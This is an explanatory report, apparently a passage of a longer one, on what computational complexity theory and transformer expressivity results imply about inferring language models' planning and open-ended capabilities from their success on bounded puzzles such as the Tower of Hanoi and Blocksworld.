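# What a language model's success on bounded problems says about its ability to plan, persuade and make discoveries

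## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they use these predictions to produce answers, plans and computer code. Researchers mostly test them on problems of fixed size with checkable answers. But people worry about models' ability to carry out long plans, change minds and make discoveries, and these tasks have no fixed size. It is an open question how far the test results support conclusions about those abilities. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, provides part of the answer.

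Suppose a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on one of them. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,023 moves, and the model makes them all correctly. Someone then asks whether the same model could run a six-month campaign to win a local referendum. The solution seems to be evidence of some ability, since few people could make a thousand correct moves in a row without losing their place.

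Hanoi is a *bounded problem*, one with a fixed, fully stated input and an answer that anyone can check. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of nine puzzles, defines each puzzle by its valid states, legal moves and goal, so a solution is clearly right or wrong. The campaign is an *open-ended task*, which means that nobody can specify in advance all the options, all the relevant facts and the standard of success.

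The most obvious difference between the Tower of Hanoi and a political campaign is size. Ten discs on three pegs allow 3^10 = 59,049 arrangements, while nobody could list everything a campaign manager might do in a day. The puzzle's whole state is also visible, whereas a campaign manager can't see most of what matters, such as what undecided voters think and how much money the other side has left. Opponents, journalists and volunteers react to what the manager does, which discs don't. An illegal move in Hanoi shows up at once, but a bad leaflet may lose votes that nobody ever traces back to it. Finally, the puzzle has a test of success and the campaign has only a partial one, since people may argue for years over whether a narrow win was worth having if it depended on a promise the winners couldn't keep.

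These differences are matters of degree, and a problem can have some without the others. In chess, the opponent reacts to each move, but both players can see the whole board. Poker players can't see all of each other's cards, but the result of every hand can still be counted in chips.

### How work grows with size

Complexity theorists call the length of a problem's input its *instance size*, written n. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the field's central question as how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with n. Theorists count polynomial growth as efficient and exponential growth as inefficient. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers is polynomial, taking about n² steps, while trying every string of n bits is exponential, taking 2^n steps. At n = 10, the first takes about 100 steps and the second 1,024. At n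 = 100, they take about 10,000 and 10^30.

The dividing line is a convention with obvious counterexamples. A method that took 1.00000001^n steps would be exponential, but it would be faster than a polynomial method that took n^10,000 steps at any size people care about. Aaronson defends the convention on the empirical grounds that such growth rates rarely turn up and that polynomial methods have mostly proved to be the usable ones.

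Hanoi is a slightly odd case because its solution is long but not hard to work out. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length, and twenty discs take just over a million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system built from language models completed a task of that length without an error. A one-sentence rule generates every solution: to move n discs, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it.

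### Four classes of problem

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts how, in 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur found such an algorithm for testing whether a number is prime. Nobody had known for certain that this problem was in P, and other problems that have looked hard for decades could also turn out to be in P.

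NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. One example is whether a round trip of at most 500 kilometres can visit every town on a list. A route that does so proves the answer is yes, and checking it only means adding up the distances. If the answer is no, there may be no comparably short proof.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for all of them. Finding the shortest round trip is an example. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP, as the 500-kilometre question is in its general form.

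People do solve large instances of such problems. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and researchers finished proving in May 2004 that no shorter one existed, using computation that would have taken a single computer about 85 years. NP-hardness is a property of the general problem, so it doesn't rule out solving a particular instance. The tour was shortest only on a mathematical map, which leaves out road closures and delivery windows.

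PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A natural example is a game in which two players take turns setting switches on or off, and one of them wins if the final settings satisfy a stated condition. If there are two switches and the condition is that they differ, that player wins when moving second but loses when moving first, because the opponent then copies the move. With a hundred switches, no single list of moves proves that a player can force a win. The player needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, and the opponent's fifty switches allow 2^50 sequences, or about 10^15. A computer can check these one at a time, erasing each before it starts the next, so it uses little memory, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of switches.

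Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect the hard problems in NP truly are hard, but whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a claimed proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that theorists have seen that problem as a warm-up to P versus NP since the late 1970s. Anthropic's paper explicitly leaves P versus NP unresolved, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

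### Worst case and average case

The classes above describe the *worst case*, the work needed on the hardest input of a given size. The *average case* is the work needed on a typical input drawn from a stated distribution, and the two can differ greatly.

The standard example is SAT, which asks whether a set of conditions on on/off switches can all hold at once. Ryan Williams, an MIT complexity theorist quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, says that people solve SAT all the time in practice, although he knew of no method much faster than 2^n in the worst case. If the claims that OpenAI and Anthropic made in October 2026 against the Exponential Time Hypothesis hold up, the worst case improves for 3-SAT, a restricted form of the problem, though not necessarily enough to make large instances easy. An input can be hard for an algorithm even when a person finds it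 easy. For example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes without sharing. But when the task is written as a SAT problem, theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time to reach the same conclusion, because they go on trying one placement after another.

However, some problems are hard on average, not just on rare inputs. Modern cryptography depends on these problems, and for a few, such as computing discrete logarithms, a random input is known to be as hard as the worst one.

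Defining an average requires a distribution over problem instances, which is hard to specify for open-ended tasks. A researcher can state exactly how to draw Sudoku grids at random, but nobody has a distribution over political campaigns. Aaronson concedes that even for mathematical problems it is hard to explain what "the types of instances that normally arise in practice" means.

### What success at one size shows

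P, NP and PSPACE are classes of infinite families of problems, so strictly speaking they don't determine how hard a single instance is. Perfect play in chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time as n grows. On the ordinary 8 × 8 board, it takes a constant number of steps, something like 10^60, which is more than any computer will ever perform.

A related difficulty, which matters more for interpreting test results, is that one question belongs to many families of questions. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than itself and 1. This is an instance of "is this large number composite?", which people find very hard, and also of "is this large number, ending in 0, composite?", which they find trivial. A correct answer doesn't show whether the person can solve the harder problem or only the trivial one. Similarly, a model's correct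 ten-disc solution doesn't show whether it can solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs or only with ten.

The extreme case is a lookup table, a stored list of questions with their answers. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of multiplication tables, which children memorize so that they don't have to calculate. For ten-disc Hanoi, the table would list the best next move for each of the 59,049 arrangements, and it would fit in a small file. It would pass every ten-disc test from any starting position but contain nothing about eleven discs. Extending the table to every size up to some limit N would still leave it without answers for N + 1. Success at fixed sizes, however often repeated, therefore can't logically prove anything about growth. Aaronson acknowledges that critics make the same complaint about complexity theory itself, that no finite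 amount of data can confirm or refute a claim about what happens as n goes to infinity.

The table soon becomes too large to exist, though. Aaronson imagines one that holds every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits, each paired with what a given person would say next. Because this table is finite, a computer could in principle pass for human by consulting it. Aaronson uses this point against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that no computer could match human mathematicians. But the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) explains that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the sentences.

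Several philosophers and computer scientists had already drawn a further conclusion in reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that converses well and understands nothing. They said that if a program that converses this well is also small and fast, we can explain how it does so only by supposing that it represents concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it as an account of which programs have minds. This report needs only the weaker point that a compact program's success is some evidence that it uses a general method, so the question of mind can stay open.

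Correct answers are strong evidence that a model is calculating when there are too many possible problems for it to have stored the answers. There are roughly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so even at one bit per answer it could store the products of fewer than one pair in a million. If it multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly nearly every time, it is calculating. Success at ten-disc Hanoi is weak evidence of calculation, because a model could easily store a move for each of the 59,049 positions, and solving the puzzle from the usual starting position takes only 1,023 moves.

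Ruling out a table still leaves a great deal of room between a table and a method that works at every size. A result from learning theory, due to Leslie Valiant, makes the gap precise. Suppose a learner considers |H| possible rules, one of which is true, and finds a rule that fits m examples drawn independently at random. If

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of future cases. Take rules that fit in 1,000 bits, so that |H| = 2^1000, and ask for at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence. About 70,000 examples are enough. Short rules that fit a lot of data do generalise, and this comes close to a proof of it.

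The theorem applies only when future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Aaronson regards this restriction as its most serious drawback. He writes that the theorem describes a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's papers, but not Einstein predicting phenomena unlike any that people had observed. A test on larger puzzles breaks the condition, because a sample of ten-disc problems contains no twenty-disc ones. Success at a tested size is therefore good evidence that a model will succeed on similar problems of that size, and weaker evidence that it will succeed on larger ones.

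### The three links

To get from the ten-disc puzzle to the campaign, or from any bounded result to an open-ended capability, an argument has to establish three things:

1. The method scales. Whatever the model does at the tested size keeps working, at a bearable cost, as the task grows.
2. The same skill is at work in both tasks.
3. The world supplies the information and the feedback that this skill requires.

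Any of these can fail while the others hold. A model might follow the Hanoi rule through a million moves without error, which would show that it can solve very long Hanoi puzzles. But it would not have had to choose a goal, guess at a hidden fact, or drop a plan because the discs had moved by themselves. If running a campaign consists mostly of such things, the puzzle measures a different skill, however many discs it has.

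Even a model that plans well against opposition may lack the feedback it needs. A program can check millions of Tower of Hanoi moves a second against the rules. An election campaign with a weekly poll gets about 26 readings in six months, each with sampling error, and then one vote. The planner can't determine through computation alone what voters would have done if the leaflet had been different. Feedback is easier to get in some other fields. For example, someone who proposes a mathematical proof can have a computer check it line by line, as often as necessary.

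A claim that a method scales on open-ended tasks also has to name the quantity that grows. Nobody has said what this quantity, n, is for a campaign. It might be months, voters, or the number of decisions, and the work could grow quickly with one of these and hardly at all with another. Aaronson has the same problem with conversation. He doubts that it makes sense to extend the test to unlimited length, since human conversational capacity is finite.

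Failure on a bounded problem doesn't reliably predict failure on open-ended work either. Puzzles usually demand an exact answer and sometimes the best one, while much of life accepts a good one. Being sure of the best answer can take much more work than finding a good one, as the Swedish tour shows. By June 2003 the researchers knew that Helsgaun's route was within a hundredth of one percent of the shortest possible, but they needed nearly another year to close the gap, which was too small to matter to a driver. Open-ended work also lets people choose what to attempt. Aaronson asks how mathematicians have made such progress if finding proofs is intractable in general, and suggests that they may favour problems with a special structure that makes them easier. A campaign manager can also choose which problems to take on, and needs only a better plan than the other side's.

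## Theory: what a transformer can compute

How much a model can calculate before it answers partly determines whether its method keeps working as a problem grows. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which perform a fixed number of sequential steps for each token (a word or piece of a word). Theorists have worked out which problems a transformer can solve within that limit, and how much more it can do if it writes down intermediate results.

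### Why the number of layers matters

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first computes, for every position, a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with the most weight on the most relevant ones. This step is called attention. The layer then applies a small calculation to the result at each position separately.

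All positions do this at the same time, but a layer can't start until the layer below it has finished. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can depend on one another in sequence. A model with 60 layers has 60 sequential stages whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand, so the extra words only add calculations that run in parallel.

Theorists work out which problems this rules out by translating the transformer into a circuit, a network of simple gates without loops. Some gates compute AND, OR or NOT, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path through it. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

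*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of these results, describes how to translate a transformer into a circuit. Suppose that for an input of n tokens, every number in the model has about log n bits. Attention averages n such numbers, which majority gates can do at constant depth. The other calculations in a layer also need only constant depth. If one layer becomes a circuit c gates deep, L layers become a circuit c × L gates deep. Neither c nor L depends on n, so a transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0.

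Theorists choose log n bits because that is just enough to number the positions, about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. Unlimited precision would make transformers more powerful, but no real machine has it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant number of bits makes them weaker, limiting them to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Real models use a constant number of bits, and this sometimes matters. Llama 2's 16-bit format can't represent 257, as Li and colleagues point out, although the model reads up to 4,096 tokens.

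TC0 still includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up long lists of them. No one has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, so the claim that a problem in P is beyond a transformer of this kind relies on a conjecture, which most theorists believe.

### Shuffling five objects

One task is to say where five cups in a row, labelled A to E, end up after a list of shuffles. The order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, gives B C A D E, while reversing the order of the swaps gives C A B D E.

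A person would keep track of the current row and update it after each shuffle. There are only 120 possible rows, so each update is easy, but a list of 1,000 shuffles takes 1,000 updates in sequence. Many helpers working at the same time could finish faster. One would combine the first two shuffles into a single shuffle, another would combine the next two, and so on, leaving 500 shuffles after the first round and one after the tenth. The number of rounds grows slowly, as the logarithm of the list's length, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers however long the list is.

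Nobody knows how to compose a long sequence of permutations of five objects with a constant-depth circuit unless it has an enormous number of gates. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits whose gates have at most two inputs. If TC0 contained it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, and most theorists think they aren't. Constant-depth circuits can compose permutations of four objects without so many gates, because those permutations have a simpler algebraic structure.

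Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch, with up to 64 million newly generated examples for each list length. Models without a chain of thought mostly got about 20% of positions right, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote down the row after each shuffle could solve the task.

To test whether the chain helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate rows without writing them down and rereading them. These models had the same extra information but still did little better than guessing. Even shallow models of this kind did well at moderate lengths when the task was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, which constant-depth circuits can do.

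### What written steps add

Each token a model writes becomes input to the next pass through its layers, so that pass can start from a finished intermediate result. Li and colleagues use this in their proof to construct, for any circuit with T gates, a transformer that computes one gate per token. The transformer uses attention to look up the gate's two inputs, computes the output and writes it down for later use. Writing T tokens therefore lets the model carry out T steps in sequence.

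This also explains the result of an older experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as its working would have been. It did no better than when it answered immediately, since dots don't carry results forward. A model that fed its internal vectors back to the first layer, an approach called latent thought, would also gain sequential steps, without having to put its intermediate results into words.

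In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) considered a transformer that writes t(n) tokens before answering an input of length n. They showed that it can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does in t(n) steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

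| Intermediate steps | Number for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem; nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial | a million for n², a billion for n³ | Exactly the problems in P |
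| Unbounded | no limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

In the second row, ten steps are no better than none because ten steps with two possible outcomes each make only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one that is consistent, which adds only a constant to its depth.

The positive results depend on an idealised design. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, each position sees only the positions before it, and the model rescales its vectors in a slightly unusual way. Their limits on what a transformer can compute in t(n) steps don't depend on these assumptions. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, researchers have since shown that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write.

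The TC0 result describes a model that has to answer immediately, and people now rarely use models that way on hard problems. For a model that reasons at length, the limit is the number of steps it can practically run. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is likely intractable in practice.

### How many steps a problem needs

The same theorems give minimum lengths for a chain of thought. If a problem takes n⁶ time on a Turing machine, t(n)² must be at least about n⁶, so the model must write at least about n³ tokens. A logarithmic number of tokens isn't enough for the cup problem unless TC0 equals NC1. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025), cited in the survey, derived lower bounds for a range of common algorithmic problems, assuming a simplified kind of attention.

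It also follows that many short chains can't always replace a long one. Suppose a model writes a polynomial number of separate chains, each of logarithmic length, and takes a majority vote. A TC0 circuit can compute each chain, and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure is still in TC0. Voting can correct random errors, but if the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 is right, this procedure can't solve the cup problem at every length, while a single chain of linear length can.

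### Does the cost of inference rule out agents?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the fixed amount of work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote the paper with his son Varin. Landymore reports in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that it had not been peer-reviewed when a Wired article brought it to wide attention.

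Sikka and Sikka start from the number of operations attention requires. For an input of N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, it takes on the order of N² · d operations, whatever the input means. In their example, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. Some tasks need more operations than that. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that computers can solve more problems when given more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model or an agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate". They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks, because checking can be as hard as solving.

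They are right that a short prompt can describe a task too large for any single pass through a model, such as listing every string of 100 bits. But the theorem as they state it is wrong at ordinary sizes. If N is 17 and n is smaller, n³ is below 4,913, yet they measured the model performing 109 billion operations. The formula N² · d gives fewer than a million operations for that prompt because it omits most of the model's work, which grows in proportion to N.

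The matrix example has a similar problem. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain all 2n² entries of the two matrices. For n = 100, that means at least 20,000 tokens. The square of 20,000 is 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications. Matrix multiplication also consists only of products and sums, which TC0 circuits can compute. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems need cubic time, but it doesn't show that any particular task is one of them.

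Sikka and Sikka also discuss how to confirm that a round trip through 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10^17 routes to compare, which assumes that the checker uses no shortcuts. A standard method that stores the best way through each subset of the cities takes about n² · 2^n steps for n cities, or some 400 million for 20.

The most important question is whether a model can solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning. Sikka and Sikka give two reasons to think it can't. The first is that each token still comes from the same limited operation. But Merrill and Sabharwal show that a polynomial number of these operations is enough to solve every problem in P, which includes every problem solvable in cubic time. The second reason, that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks, is stronger. At one step per token, a task that takes n³ steps exceeds a budget of 100,000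 tokens once n reaches 47. But this limit depends on how much money and time people will spend, and paying for more tokens raises it.

Agents also call a model many times and keep notes between calls. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They proved that a single fixed-precision transformer of a common design can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. This doesn't contradict the last row of the table, where precision may grow with the length of the text. They also proved that such a transformer, combined with a memory and simple tools for copying text in and out of it, can simulate any Turing machine at one step per cycle.

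They also tried it on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In the agent version, a model chose the next operation, a tool copied out the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and another tool put the result back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent version was more accurate than the same model answering in one go, by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

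On short expressions the agents were sometimes worse, since every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. Thirty operations take about 60 calls, and if each call is right 99% of the time, all 60 are right only about 55% of the time. Repeated calls remove the theoretical limit, but they make the result depend heavily on the reliability of each step. All three models are small or old by current standards, so the exact gains are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

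External programs weaken the argument further. A program that multiplies matrices is a few lines long, whether the matrices have ten rows or ten thousand. The model only has to write those lines, and an ordinary processor does the rest. The compute used in inference limits how much calculation the model does itself, but not how much it can have a program do. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention composite systems as a remedy. Their theorem therefore applies to a single pass, and most agents don't work that way. Some tasks may still be too hard for any computer, but that depends on the tasks.

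### A claimed ceiling on reasoning depth

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, argues for a limit that would affect current models much sooner. On Guo's account, the number of layers and the width of the vectors limit how much information each step of reasoning can carry, and training can't raise this limit. Beyond a certain depth of reasoning, which Guo estimates at between 19 and 31 for twelve transformer architectures, accuracy falls faster than exponentially. Guo reports that further training on solutions of ideal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

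If the ceiling applies to planning, a model working alone would soon fail at plans in which forty steps each depend on the one before, which would matter a lot for open-ended tasks. This seems to conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine for any polynomial number of steps without losing accuracy. Both claims can be true only if real models lack something the theorem assumes. This could be numerical precision that grows with the length of the chain, or weights chosen by hand rather than found by training.

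The measurements also can't establish the whole claim. A failed attempt at further training shows that one method didn't help, but only the proof could show that no method would. Guo also cites SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work, on which systems with tools beat the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 at about a third of the cost per task. But tools help programmers for many reasons unrelated to reasoning depth, such as letting them run the code to see whether it works.

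Even if Guo is right, the ceiling applies only to a model's unaided reasoning. The thesis treats it as the point at which a system should hand work to tools. A system can also divide a long task into pieces that each stay below the limit, which is how one system went far beyond 31 steps and solved the million-step Hanoi puzzle.

### What exists, what training finds, and at what size

Most of the positive results above show only that some setting of a transformer's weights solves a problem. Theorists usually chose those weights by hand, and training may never find them, so someone still has to test whether it does. Impossibility results carry over to real models more easily, because a limit that holds for all weights also holds for whichever weights training produces. If theorists prove that a kind of transformer can't do a task at every size, nobody needs to try training one to do so.

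Qiao and colleagues prove one theorem about training itself. They assume that training draws the weights at random from a smooth distribution and that the model may use only a limited number of different chains of thought for each input. Under these assumptions, the probability that training produces a transformer that evaluates arithmetic correctly at every length is zero, even with unlimited precision. Correctness at every length is a very strict requirement, because a model that was right on every expression of up to a billion symbols and wrong on some longer one would fail.

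This strictness affects nearly all the limits in this section, which concern inputs that grow without limit. Real models have a maximum input length, and the limits may begin to matter only far beyond it. In the cup problem, for example, combining shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and twenty for a million. If a transformer needed three layers for each round, 60 layers would be enough for a million shuffles. By the theorem, any fixed number of layers must eventually fail, but a model of ordinary depth could in principle handle any list that people are likely to give it. Li and colleagues' models did no better than chance on much shorter lists, partly because they were shallow and perhaps also because training didn't produce the pairwise method.

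Li and colleagues' theorem implies that transformers with constant precision can't count once sequences are long enough. Yet their 16-bit models were very accurate at adding numbers and finding the remainder after division. They explain that the sequences were too short for the limit to show.

Some of the bounds are too loose to matter in practice. Qiao and colleagues proved that changing one token in an input of length n changes the output of a transformer with L layers by at most C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n, where C is a constant that depends on the model. The bound approaches zero as n grows, so in a long enough text a single token hardly affects the output. But for a model with 32 layers and C equal to 1, the bound at a million tokens is about 10^29, which rules out nothing. It falls below 1 only when the input reaches about 10^68 tokens. For a model of that size, then, the theorem gives no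 reason to expect trouble in any text that could exist. Experiments are needed to find out how models behave on longer problems.

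## Theory: how hard planning, persuasion and discovery are

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve any problem in P if it can write enough of them, so it matters how many steps planning, persuasion and discovery take. Theorists can determine that number only for a formal problem, with stated inputs and a test of success. Formalizing a human activity leaves parts of it out, and the theorems don't cover those parts.

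### Planning with everything in view

The standard formal model of planning is propositional STRIPS, named after an early planning program. It describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal.

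Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives an example with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Moving C to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and A is clear. In this format, a problem with 20 blocks has 420 facts and 7,600 possible actions, which fit in a small file. But the 20 blocks can form a single tower in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, not counting arrangements with several towers. Helmert (2009) notes in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the description.

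Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. To show that polynomial memory is enough, he uses the fact that a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with n facts, and therefore at most 2^n states, it has fewer than 2^n steps. An algorithm can pick a possible halfway state, look for a plan to reach it and a plan from there to the goal, and split each of those in the same way. After n halvings only single steps are left, so the algorithm has to remember only about n states at a time. However, it may have to try every possible halfway state at every level, which takes exponential time.

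Bylander showed that planning is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE by turning computations into planning problems. The facts record which symbol is in each position of a computer's memory, and the actions carry out the steps of its program. A plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. The proof works even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026), the problem is NP-hard when each action has only one of each, but nobody knows whether it is in NP.

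A delivery schedule probably doesn't contain a disguised computation of this kind. Bylander therefore also worked out which restrictions on the actions make planning easier:

| What the actions may do | Does any plan exist? | Does a plan of at most k steps exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Make facts true, but never false | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Require certain facts to be true, and change only one fact | Polynomial | NP-complete |
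| Have any effects, but require nothing beforehand | Polynomial | NP-complete |

The last row shows why finding a short plan can be much harder than finding a plan of any length. If actions have no preconditions and only make facts true, a planner can reach the goal by taking all of them. Reaching it with as few actions as possible is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Another example of set cover is hiring the smallest team whose members together speak ten languages.

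Planning programs nevertheless work well in many fields. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports Bylander's explanation that people analyse each field and use algorithms suited to it. Bylander also cites his earlier finding that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution. As with SAT, the worst case can be much harder than the average one.

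Low *width* is one kind of structure that makes planning easier. A search method called IW(k) keeps a new state only if it makes some combination of at most k facts true for the first time. With 420 facts there are about 88,000 pairs, so the search stays manageable for k = 2. The method finds a shortest plan whenever the problem's width is at most k, and many standard test problems have low width if the goal is a single fact. But Nguyen (2026) proves in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* that, even given the only shortest plan, it is NP-hard to tell whether the width is 1 or grows in proportion to the number of facts. A planner may therefore be working on an easy problem with no fast way to confirm that it is easy.

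### Blocksworld, where any plan is easy

The three-block problem comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle that researchers have used for decades to test planning methods. The table has room for every block, and a move takes one block from the top of a stack to the table or to another stack. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) describes a method that always works, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. For m blocks this takes at most 2m moves, and working out the plan takes time proportional to the size of the problem.

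A better method moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can. It never moves a block more than twice, and every misplaced block has to move at least once, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Gupta and Nau's version takes time proportional to the cube of the problem's size. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux reduce this to linear time, and their programs handle ten thousand blocks in a second. On average, the plans were well under twice the shortest length.

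Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. With only one deadlock, either will do. But a block can belong to several deadlocks, and moving it to the table may resolve them all. The shortest plan therefore moves the smallest set of blocks that resolves every deadlock, and finding this set is the hard part. Without deadlocks, the simple method already finds a shortest plan.

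Small changes to the rules can make the puzzle much harder. If the table has limited room and blocks vary in size, some problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, require exponentially long plans.

### Hidden facts and opponents

In all these problems, the planner knows the starting state and the result of every action, so anyone can check a 100-step plan by following it through once. If 30 true-or-false facts are unknown, there are about a billion possible starting states. A plan that can't rely on further observation has to work from all of them, and following it through once shows only that it works from one.

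When the starting state is unknown, a plan has to work for every possible start. Deciding whether such a plan exists belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ even for short plans. This class is one level above NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Without a limit on plan length, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The planner has to keep track of which states are still possible, and five yes-or-no facts give 32 states and therefore 2^32, or about four billion, different sets of states.

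A planner that can make observations while acting is usually more likely to succeed, but a complete plan must then include a response to every possible observation. Ten yes-or-no observations can produce 1,024 branches. An opponent's moves also create branches, and the opponent chooses them to make the plan fail. Even if the game always ends after a modest number of turns, deciding whether the planner can force a win is PSPACE-complete, as in the game with switches.

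People can usually avoid most of the work of preparing for everything by planning a little, acting, seeing what happens and planning again. This is risky when they can't undo an early mistake. The formal models also assume a complete list of possible facts and moves, which a campaign manager doesn't have, so the theorems cover only part of the problem.

### A planning problem built from the planner

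Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a different kind of limit on planning. It depends on three strict definitions:

- An *accurate* system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- A *trusted* system is one that people assume to be accurate.
- A *human-level* system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

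A proof shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and at least as capable as people. Any deterministic system that is accurate and trusted will answer "don't know" to some planning problem for which people have a short proof that no plan exists.

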